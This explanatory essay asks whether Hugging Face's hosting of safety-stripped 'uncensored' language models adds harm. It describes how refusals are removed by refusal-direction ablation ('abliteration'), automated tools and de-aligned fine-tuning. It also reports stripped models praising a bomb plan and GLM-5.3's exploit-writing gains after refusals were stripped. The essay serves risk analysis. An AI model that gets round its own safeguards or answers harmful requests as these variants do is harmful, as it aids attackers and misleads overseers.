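# What hosting safety-stripped AI models adds when base models and stripping tools are already public

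## What are safety-stripped models, and what does a hub do when it hosts one?

A stripped variant of a language model is a copy that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses the requests its developer trained it to refuse. The people who make these copies usually call them "uncensored". Hubs are sites that store, index and serve AI models that other people upload. The most popular hub, Hugging Face, hosts thousands of stripped variants. It has more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), which announced NVIDIA's agreement to buy the company for about $12.93 billion.

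### Weights, base models and official releases

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns the text a user types into the text it returns. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a radio report of May 2026, compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. OpenAI keeps the weights behind ChatGPT on its own servers, and Anthropic does the same with Claude, so users can send requests but have no direct access to the weights. Other developers publish their weights, as OpenAI does for some models. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on a private computer without an internet connection, and modify it. The developer cannot see what people ask the downloaded copy.

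Developers make a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights until it can predict how passages in a vast body of text continue. The result is a base model, which has learned much of what the text contains, from grammar to organic chemistry, but has no consistent way of responding to users. It may follow a question with more questions, because questions often appear in lists in the text it learned from.

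The developer then post-trains the model, training it further on instructions and suitable replies. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) describes this as multiple rounds of fine-tuning for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Fine-tuning means training an existing set of weights a little more on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Post-training also adds many practical skills, and the resulting model is the official release. Developers of open-weight models often publish the base model alongside it.

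Developers use post-training to teach models to refuse certain requests. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also add separate filters for inputs and outputs. A downloaded model comes without those filters, so its refusals depend only on its weights, which anyone who has them can change. Abliteration, for example, edits the weights without retraining so that the internal signal behind refusals doesn't form, while leaving most of the model's knowledge and abilities intact.

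### From fine-tuning to automated tools

People have posted safety-stripped models on Hugging Face since at least 2023. The early makers relied on fine-tuning, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how criminals use these models, describes two kinds of training data used to make them. De-aligned data are examples with the refusals and moral asides removed, so the model never trains on a refusal. Toxic data contain harmful answers, and a model trained on them may learn harmful material that it lacked before.

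Eric Hartford, one of the early makers of these models, argued for them in *Uncensored Models* (2023), partly on the basis of ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He also gave an engineering reason. A person who wants to give a model their own rules needs an "unaligned instruct model" to build on, meaning one that already follows instructions but has no refusals built in. Such a model differs from a base model, and the difference is important to the argument over hosting.

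In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported a shorter way to remove refusals. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, they found that refusal depended on a single "direction", roughly a pattern of internal activity that can be stronger or weaker. Erasing this pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones. After the erasure, one model wrote an article accusing a US president of heroin addiction, which it had previously refused to do. The researchers could also make the erasure permanent by editing the weights, with little effect on the model's other abilities. Hobbyists took up the idea under the name "abliteration".

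*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reviews later work that complicates this account. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each govern refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Zhao's group studied jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a refusal, and found that a jailbroken model could still represent a request as harmful. If the same holds for edited weights, a stripped variant may also represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

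Abliteration required knowledge of a model's internals until late 2025. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) records that the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann then released a tool that automates it. NPR reported that the process can take just a few minutes. Weidmann told NPR that a language model resembles a search engine, and that criminals use it for the same reason they use any other tool. By spring 2026, abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumbered models stripped by other methods, according to research that NPR cites from NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium with US government support.

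### How many there are

NPR reported more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Part of that tenfold rise comes from the growth of the site. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counted 555,755 models on Hugging Face in March 2024, and Huang's figure for September 2026 is over 3 million. The share of models that are abliterated therefore about doubled, from roughly one in a thousand to one in five hundred, but it is still tiny.

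Other totals differ because people have counted different things. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 models in July 2026, under several tags that all mean the safeguards have been removed. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) used 8,608 repositories of models with modified safety behaviour. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models and 8,164 repackaged copies separately.

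Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 models without safeguards, including models that never had any. Their most popular example, with over 19 million downloads, is a base model as its developer published it, so those downloads don't measure demand for stripped variants.

How people use the models is much harder to establish because the models run on private machines. NPR's evidence is anecdotal. Several X users said they had made pornography, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. The people NPR interviewed also mentioned legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

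### What a hub does with an upload

Hugging Face provides several services for each model it hosts, and it could withdraw some while keeping the rest.

The simplest service a hub provides is storage. Each model has its own repository, a folder that keeps successive versions of the files and that anyone with the address can copy. Even a modest model's weights take up several gigabytes, so somebody has to pay for the disks and bandwidth. Hugging Face has both free and paid accounts, and uploaders don't need to run a server. Any large file host or file-sharing network could also store and distribute the files.

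Search and tags are harder to replace. A folder of weights looks much the same whether or not the model refuses harmful requests, and the only direct way to find out is to install the model and send it some. Lin and colleagues estimated that installation takes at least ten minutes per model. At that rate, a single machine running continuously would need about 13 years to get through the 700,000 models that Hugging Face held in June 2024. Instead of testing every model, the researchers inferred which ones were uncensored from their descriptions and their links to other models and datasets. An ordinary visitor can search for "uncensored". This relies on uploaders labeling their models honestly, and Lin and colleagues found many labels incomplete, but a maker who wants an audience has good reason to use the word.

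The site also counts downloads and sorts models by the count. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* used this ordering to choose the 4,023 most popular repositories for close inspection. The ordering can also guide people who can't judge a model themselves. Some stripped variants work badly, and a high download count suggests, though it doesn't prove, that a copy at least runs and works roughly as labeled.

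A hub also carries models in convenient formats. Developers usually publish weights at a precision that suits data-centre hardware. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes, which is too much for many home computers. Quantization rounds the weights so that they take less space. At half a byte per weight, the same model takes about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop, with some loss of quality. Volunteers quantize other people's models and upload the results, so one stripped variant can appear on the site many times. The conversion has nothing to do with refusals, and volunteers do the same for official releases.

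Hugging Face and similar registries also let users load a model in one step. A program on the user's computer takes the model's name, fetches the right files and starts a conversation, so the user never handles the weights. This service depends on the others because the program needs a stable address, a known format and a name to look up.

Hugging Face scans models for malicious code, since files from strangers can carry malware. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, says the company has partnered with a security firm, Protect AI, to run the scans, and that users can see the results before they download a model. Someone who gets a stripped variant from an anonymous link doesn't have this protection. The scan only looks for code that would attack the person downloading the model, so it doesn't test whether the model would help that person harm others.

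### What Hugging Face prohibits

Hugging Face's content policy covers models as well as text and images. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page in an archive of companies' terms, has an August 2026 copy of the policy, dated 10 April 2025. The computer security clause, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Clear violations of this clause are subject to immediate action. Another clause, in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, covers sexual content involving minors, sexual content made without consent, terrorist content, harassment, hate speech and the publication of private information. Hugging Face can remove a model or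 disable access to it, and can suspend or close the uploader's account.

These clauses do not mention refusals. Lin and colleagues treat uploading an uncensored model as a violation in itself, but Stokel-Walker points out that a person who removes a model's safeguards has not necessarily designed it for an attack. The wording better supports Stokel-Walker, because the ban on attack tools depends on what the content is designed for, and a general-purpose model that answers everything is not specifically designed for attacks. That argument does not cover a model whose maker advertises it for hacking. Hugging Face removed one such model in October 2026, although Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still available in November.

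Another clause requires users, before uploading anything, to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that others could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Uploading a stripped variant that complies with any request is hard to reconcile with that duty. But ConductAtlas indexes the clause as an obligation on Australian users, so it may apply to only a small share of uploaders.

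Lin and colleagues report that Hugging Face does not screen for uncensored models in advance and steps in only when users complain. The company has long preferred to let users settle disputes themselves. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), it promised to seek agreement between users and repository owners, "intervening only when necessary". It acknowledges in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that openness comes with less control over risk. It has also reserved the right to moderate further kinds of content as machine learning advances, so it could act against stripped variants as a class.

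Specialists are divided on whether a hub should host these models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the site is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Weidmann answered that his tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

How much harm would Hugging Face prevent by removing every stripped variant if the base models, official releases and stripping tools stayed public? Which of the hub's services would account for the reduction?

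## What would have to be true for hosting to add no harm?

The argument that removal would prevent nothing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Base models do not refuse harmful requests, and many of them are public.
2. Anyone can strip an official release quickly and cheaply.
3. A person set on harm who cannot download a ready-made variant will use a base model or strip an official release instead.
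4. So removing the ready-made variants changes nothing.

The first two premises are about what is technically possible, and a researcher with a computer can test them. The third is about what people do. Someone who could strip a model in a few minutes may never do it, because they haven't heard that it's possible or because the first error message puts them off.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI risks guided by more than 100 experts, contradicts the third premise for part of the public. It says many users will probably lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and it describes the removal of models by sites such as Hugging Face as "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users". It adds that motivated people can still get copies that others have saved or uploaded elsewhere. The report doesn't estimate the size of either group, so these claims rest on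 expert judgement.

The third premise also leaves out people who do not yet intend harm. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the research consortium NCITE, told NPR that he worried less about the information abliterated models provide than about the way some of them encourage users. In demonstrations, he had seen a model cheerfully praise a plan to build a bomb, and he asked listeners to imagine its effect on someone with no other social contact. Hunter was describing a possibility and did not cite a case. But a person could download an "uncensored" model out of curiosity, with no intent to do harm, and then be encouraged by it. Without a ready-made copy, that person might not have stripped a model themselves.

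### Counting the harm that removal prevents

The dispute is about the counterfactual harm of hosting, which is the harm that occurs when a variant is hosted minus the harm that would occur if it were not. This difference can be zero even when people do serious harm with hosted variants. If a scammer writes his messages with a stripped model from Hugging Face, but would otherwise have written equally good ones with a copy from another site, his victims lose the same money either way.

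Suppose that n people in some group would use the hosted variant, and that each would do an average amount of harm h with it. While the variant is up, the group does n × h of harm. After a removal, a share q of the group, the give-up share, ends up with no stripped variant at all. The others find another copy or make their own, and between them they still do n × (1 − q) × h. Those who gave up turn to the best substitute they have left, such as a base model, an official release or a search engine. With it they can still do a fraction r of the harm, which comes to n × q × h × r. Subtracting both amounts from n × h leaves n × q × h × (1 − r), and adding up the groups gives the total:

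harm prevented = sum over groups of n × q × h × (1 − r)

The first premise is a claim about r. If a base model serves a harmful purpose as well as a stripped variant does, r is close to 1 and it doesn't matter how many people give up. The second premise is a claim about q, because people who can easily strip a model have less reason to give up. If q is close to 0, it doesn't matter how poor the base models are. The argument needs only one of the two premises to hold for any given group, but at least one must hold for every group that could do much harm. Intermediate values of both are not enough, since removal would still prevent a quarter of a group's harm if q and r were each one half.

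Several kinds of evidence bear on these terms, and some of them concern matters that the three premises leave out.

| Evidence | Premise it tests | Term it informs |
|---|---|---|
| How useful base models' answers to harmful requests are | 1 | r |
| The time, money and skill that stripping takes | 2 | q |
| What people do after a site removes something they want | 3 | q |
| How often official releases refuse in the first place | none | r |
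| How novices perform with a model and with ordinary sources | none | h and r |
| Download counts | none | n, roughly |

The last three rows can support either side. An official release that already answers most harmful requests is a good substitute, so r would be high even if base models were useless. If models barely help novices, removal would prevent little harm by novices, whatever the value of q. Download counts are of little use for estimating n, because they combine downloads by criminals, novelists and programs that fetch the same file every night.

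The formula adds up separate groups because h and q probably vary together. Committed criminals probably have a high h and a low q, because they would do a lot of damage and would find another copy. Curious teenagers probably have a low h and a high q. Multiplying the average h by the average q would therefore overstate the harm that removal prevents, by crediting it with stopping serious criminals who would carry on. Considering only the committed criminals, whose q is near 0, would be the opposite mistake, because it would overlook the harm that removal could prevent in other groups.

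Removing stripped models from hosting sites would matter most for people who want to do harm but have little technical skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the open-weight GLM models. It separates ordinary users, who do not modify weights, from skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't need to learn how to strip a model, because a more capable team can do it once and release the result for them to download. Hosting helps these users less with the largest models, which take so much computing power and expertise to run that Tse and colleagues consider the risk from them to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

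The formula is a simplification. It counts someone who finds another copy after a month as unaffected, although a month's delay may prevent some harm. It also leaves out what legitimate users lose. And r could exceed 1 for some people if a removal sent them to a criminal forum where they found worse things than the model they were looking for.

### One copy, one hub or every large hub

"Not hosted" can describe several situations, and the answer depends on which of them serves as the baseline.

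If Hugging Face removed a single copy of a variant, q would be close to 0 for nearly everyone, because the same search would return near-identical files. 10a Labs counted more repackaged copies than originals there. If Hugging Face removed every copy of every variant, users would have to know of another site and find a working file there, or strip a model themselves. If all the large hubs did the same, users would be left with private links, file-sharing networks and the stripping tools. Each wider removal should raise q but have little effect on r, because the base models, official releases and search engines would remain available.

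Removing a variant from several hubs can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing it from each hub alone. Suppose that two hubs host the same variant and that users move freely between them. If only one hub removes it, almost nothing changes. If both do, removal has its full effect, and the hub that acts second seems to have produced all of it. Each hub could therefore be right that its own removal would prevent almost nothing, but wrong to conclude that the same is true of removal by both.

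The right baseline therefore depends on who is deciding. An uploader controls one copy and Hugging Face controls one site, while a government or an agreement among hubs could cover several sites. For Hugging Face, the relevant comparison is between its site with stripped variants and its site without them, taking into account how others would respond to their removal. Other hubs might also remove them, or might take in the uploaders who had to leave.

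AI companies use similar reasoning about one another. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six companies' safety policies refer, openly or by implication, to the risk their models add beyond that from competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, reasoning that this would add little to the total risk. According to Williams and colleagues, misuse would stay the same only if bad actors knew about the riskier model, could switch to it with little friction, and gained nothing from using the two models together.

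The paper rates the first two conditions "questionable" and the third unlikely to hold. Knowledge and ease of switching matter for hubs too, because they determine how many people give up when a familiar source disappears. The third condition points to a case the formula misses. A person might use an ordinary chatbot for most of a project and a stripped variant only for the few steps the chatbot refuses. A small, mediocre variant could be worth far more to that person than its quality suggests.

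### The marginal risk framework, applied to a hub

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, which is the risk an open-weight model adds to that from closed models and older technology such as web search. They wrote with developers' releases in mind, but they allow for other baselines, so a hub can follow the same steps. One of the paper's 25 authors worked at Hugging Face.

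The analyst first names a specific threat, including who would carry it out and how. "A beginner writes phishing emails with a stripped variant" is narrow enough to estimate, while "misuse of uncensored models" is too broad. A state-backed hacking group would need a separate analysis. The second step is to establish how much of this harm would occur anyway. Kapoor and colleagues ask about a world without open-weight models. For a hub, the comparison is a world in which it hosts no stripped variants but base models, official releases and stripping tools are still public. The third step is to list existing defences, such as email filters, which catch many phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.

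The fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk, which is the harm that hosting adds after allowing for the existing risk and defences. For a hub, this means estimating q and r for the beginner with the phishing emails. The fifth step is to ask how easily defences could adapt. Email providers might improve their filters, and the hub might leave the files up but stop listing them in search results. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions, such as a guess that most beginners would not look beyond the first site.

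Kapoor and colleagues checked seven existing studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show by itself that open models add risk. They also assessed two threats themselves, and judged the marginal risk to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically and considerable for faked sexual images of real people.

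Kapoor and colleagues accept that nobody can keep general image models from spreading, since many run on a phone or a laptop. But people also fine-tune these models to produce sexual images of a specific person, and once such a version is available, people without expertise can use it easily. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that a crackdown on the distribution of these versions is "feasible and warranted", so they don't regard a modified copy as harmless merely because the original is public. The parallel with language models is imperfect, because a model made for faking sexual images has an abusive purpose, while a stripped language model has many uses and may also be easier to make at home.

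The cybersecurity finding shows how quickly such assessments become outdated. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to find security flaws automatically. In September 2026, as Stokel-Walker reports, Anthropic found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. That test measured what the model can do, not how many criminals use it. Still, a hub can't rely on a 2024 judgement that open models add little to this kind of risk.

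Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh benefits against risks and doesn't cover unforeseen dangers. They also say that it can show where several organisations need to act together but can't make them do so. Hubs that host the same variant are among the organisations that need to act together.

### When the baseline keeps rising

Critics of marginal risk assessments worry most about their repeated use. Each new model may add only a little to the risk from earlier models, so its release looks acceptable, and it then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, an abstract from a 2025 machine-learning workshop, distinguishes a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available. With the second baseline, every model can appear safe while the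 total risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep" when it happens gradually.

OpenAI's release of its open-weight gpt-oss models followed this pattern. The company concluded that the models were not substantially more dangerous than existing ones, open or closed. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls such a standard "a moving target" and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

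*marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, makes the same complaint more bluntly. A developer can shrink the marginal risk of each step by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. The post first suggested that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk would be at least a tenth of the total. A reader replied with a counterexample. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and the first such system has a 90% chance of doing so. The risk of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The author accepted the correction, which in a way strengthens the original complaint, since any of the three developers could claim to be the third and therefore to add little risk.

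Stripped variants can work the same way. The first hosted copy may make a large difference and the five-hundredth almost none, and any copy can be treated as if it were the five-hundredth. Hugging Face has a further difficulty, because many of the substitutes for any one variant are other variants on its own site. If it includes those in the baseline, the next variant appears harmless because of its own past decisions to host. An honest estimate of what the whole site adds has to exclude from the baseline everything the site could remove.

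A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that it could handicap careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. If a hub compared the present with a world that has no stripped models, it would also count harm that it can no longer prevent. A hub can use the current baseline to estimate what removing a model would achieve, and the fixed one to notice that total harm has grown.

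### "Someone else would do it anyway"

A hub might also argue that hosting stripped variants is not morally wrong, because people would get them elsewhere if it stopped. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He distinguished the claim that someone else would do it anyway from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

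Glover answered the claim about small contributions with a story about bandits. A hundred armed men raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. On the next raid, each man takes one bean from each of a hundred bowls. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. Glover concluded that harm too small to notice still counts, because each man has taken a hundred beans in total, as he did before. By the same reasoning, a hub can't excuse an upload because the upload makes stripped variants only very slightly easier to find.

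This doesn't settle the case in which someone else would step in, because the act may then add nothing. For that case, Glover considered side effects, such as the influence of one person's refusal on others. He also considered a rule he named after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who had said that the lie might come into the world but not through him. One objection Glover raised is that such a rule can put a person's own moral purity ahead of what happens to everyone else.

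In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argued that an act which makes nobody worse off can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The people in that set are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. In the shooting, that group is both gunmen. If two hubs host the same variant and removal by either alone would change nothing, the group is both hubs.

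Some courts reason similarly. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer, so no single company could have saved him by taking precautions. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold each company liable for failing to protect him.

Parfit's test fits less well when only one hub hosts a variant and a second would start if the first stopped. The second hub has done nothing yet, so it's odd to count it among those who caused the harm. Any case against the first hub then has to rest on the fact that it served the file and on what it knew about the likely uses. Unlike the gunmen, who mean to kill, a hub offers a general-purpose tool to a large crowd, many of whom may be doing nothing wrong. Before anyone can use Parfit's principle to condemn the hubs, they have to show that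 the hubs' hosting, taken together, does harm that its benefits don't justify.

*marginal risk is bs* also uses the example of a careless virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. It argues that finding a second laboratory just as careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. That's true, but the two laboratories' risks add together, so the first one's marginal risk is still nearly 1%. Two copies of the same model, however, can largely replace each other. The example shows that "others do it too" is not an excuse by itself, but it doesn't refute someone who has shown that q is near 0.

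A hub's responsibility for harm depends on what it did, knew and took part in, while the effect of removing a file depends on what other people would do next. A hub might share responsibility for harm it could not have prevented alone. Removing the file would then be a refusal to take part, with little practical benefit to potential victims. A hub might also be blameless because it had no reason to expect misuse, yet still be able to prevent a good deal of harm by taking a file down.

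### Where Woodward, Arditi and Weidmann stand

Woodward, the cybersecurity expert, argues that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. In Stokel-Walker's account, he accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but says this differs from unrestricted mass distribution. In the formula, q may be near 0 for determined criminals but not for everyone else. Woodward suggests "some conversations with the likes of Hugging Face" but does not call for a ban.

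Arditi's research gave the second premise much of its force, but he remains torn over the models it made possible.

Weidmann, who built the automated stripping tool, defends unrestricted models on grounds that don't depend on whether removing them from hosting sites would work. He objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI may say, and he told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structures forever". Someone could accept that argument and still believe that removal would prevent some harm. Weidmann is also working to keep his tool publicly available in case Hugging Face and similar sites take abliterated models down. If he succeeds, more people will be able to make their own variants after a removal instead of giving up.

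## Can a public base model do what a stripped variant does?

The first premise is that base models don't refuse harmful requests and that many of them are public. Even if both parts were true, a base model could replace a stripped variant only if it were about as useful to the same person for the same job. Developers had been publishing base models for years when Hartford and others began removing refusals in 2023, and hobbyists have since stripped thousands of finished models, which suggests that base models did not meet their needs.

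### Continuing a text

A base model only continues text, so if a user types "How do I get candle wax out of a carpet?", it may produce an irritated forum reply or an advertisement for a cleaning firm. It may also produce a good answer, but only post-training makes that the usual result.

To get an answer reliably from a base model, the user has to write the opening of a document in which the answer would come next, such as the first lines of a page from a housekeeping manual. The choice of document affects the quality of the answer, because the model predicts what that document's writer would have put next. If the document is a careless forum post, the answer will tend to be careless too. After the answer, the model may continue with the user's next question and a reply to it. If the advice fails, the user has to add the failure to the document, whereas a user of a chat model can type "that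 didn't work" and get another suggestion.

Experienced users can adapt their prompts to a base model, but a novice may not realise that this is necessary and may conclude that the model is broken. Even researchers have to make adjustments. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested refusals by giving base models requests in the format that the matching chat models use to separate the user's words from the reply. The smallest model, Qwen 1.5 with half a billion weights, worked well with this format. Gemma 2, with 9 billion, mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense until the researchers changed the format.

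Examples make up for part of the missing training. If the prompt contains several questions, each followed by a good answer, a base model will usually continue the pattern and answer the next one. So little help might be enough because models already learn to understand and address instructions during pretraining, as An, Kim and Kim (2024) propose in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. To test this, they trained models on responses alone, without the instructions, and found that the models could still follow a wide range of instructions.

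Examples therefore work best for a single reply whose form the user can show in advance. They help much less with a job that has many steps, where the model has to run a command, read an error message and decide what to try next. A handful of examples can't cover every situation that might arise. Someone also has to write them, and a novice who could write good ones would have less need of the model.

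Base models have also become more like finished ones. Alibaba, for example, mixed instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen2, so its "base" model had already seen many requests followed by suitable replies. Such a model is easier to use than an older one trained only on web text, but it may also have learned to refuse requests as an assistant would.

### Base models that refuse

Arditi and colleagues state flatly that base models do not refuse harmful requests, but their evidence on base models concerned the internal signal behind refusals. They found that harmful prompts already produced this signal before any safety training, and concluded that post-training repurposes it.

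Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1, and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, and the matching chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

Qwen and Gemma may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT conversations in their web training text, since their refusals often read like a chat model's. But Meta collected LLaMA 1's web text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and LLaMA 1 still refused about half the requests, usually in a short, blunt sentence. A model can also learn to refuse from web text in which people refuse one another.

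The percentages depend heavily on the wording around the request. Kissane and colleagues also tried Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. When the prompt only labelled the two speakers as a user and an assistant, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests. When the researchers added a sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact rates.

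The scoring also makes base models look more useful than they are, because it counts any reply without a refusal as compliance. Pythia often produced nonsense and LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the request, and neither kind of reply helps the user. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which compares three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, says the finished model refuses a request for instructions for making explosives, but says only that the base model "might not" refuse.

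Refusals are probably a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of getting a usable answer. They still weaken the premise, because a person who meets them may have to strip the base model too. Kissane and colleagues found that erasing the refusal signal almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models, but made no significant difference to LLaMA 1. Anyone prepared to strip a model would do better to strip the official release, which already follows instructions.

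### Which developers publish a base model

Publication varies between developers and sometimes between sizes of the same model.

| Model family | Developer and year | Is a base model public? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Google, 2025 | Yes |
| Llama 4 | Meta, 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek, 2025 | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, 2025 | Yes |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai, 2025 | Yes |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba, 2025 | For the smaller sizes, but not the largest |
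| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba, 2026 | For some sizes |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, 2025 | No |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, 2026 | Z.ai's download page mentions none |

Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open-weight models, noted that some sizes of Qwen3.5 came "even with base models", which suggests that its writers no longer assume a release will include a base model.

OpenAI published only the finished gpt-oss models, not their base models, so someone who wants their abilities without their refusals needs a stripped variant, either ready-made or made themselves. The person could use another developer's base model, but would get that model's knowledge and skills instead of gpt-oss's. Even when a model's base version is public, it may still be unable to do what a stripped variant does if the skill the person wants came from post-training.

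### What GLM-5.3 gained after pretraining

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, and GLM-5.3, launched that August, allow a fairly clean comparison. Z.ai states in the *GLM-5.3* model card (the description that accompanies the download) that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training".

At this stage, Z.ai trains its models to carry out tasks as well as converse. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by Z.ai and Tsinghua University, describes its use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai used its method on a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In one task, the model had to find out why a machine-learning system was training slowly, speed it up and prove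 that the results were no worse. Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them and other agents grade the attempts.

Z.ai also rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but did not intend it to improve so much at exploiting them. The company wrote in the model card that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares models on 100 tasks picked at random from an in-house Anthropic test built on open-source programs. The programs came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches widely used software for bugs, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). To succeed, a model had to take over a program's control flow, so that an attacker could decide which instructions ran next. GLM-5.3 did this in 4% of trials and GLM-5.2 in none,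 according to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected security teams, did so in 6%.

GLM-5.3's 4% success rate is a small number to base an argument on. If each model tried each task once, it amounts to four successes. If two equally able models had four successes between them, all four would be GLM-5.3's about 6% of the time by chance. Vonk also points out that Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are dangerous.

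But Z.ai's own results show the same pattern on a larger scale. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 solved 39 and GLM-5.3 solved 130, with a limit of six hours per task. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress towards a full attack, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The gain was much smaller on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and trigger a flaw, with the score rising from 77.2 to 84.5. Post-training helped most at the later stages of an attack, when the model has to turn a known weakness into a working exploit.

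In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, places it four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. Opus 4.6 also scored zero on Fasano's 100 tasks. In about 7,000 attempts at what appears to be an earlier version of that test, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 caused well over 200 crashes at the two mildest levels of a five-level scale but only one at the third level, and never took control of a program. A model can therefore be good at crashing programs and still have almost no ability to take them over.

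GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so the base model can't account for the difference between them. It also lacks everything GLM-5.2 gained from post-training, so it is probably a worse substitute for GLM-5.3 than GLM-5.2 is, though neither Anthropic nor Z.ai reports its score on these tests. A stripped GLM-5.3 should keep most of the added skill. Vonk reports that when Anthropic stripped the model, the share of clearly harmful requests it refused fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, and it did no worse on science questions.

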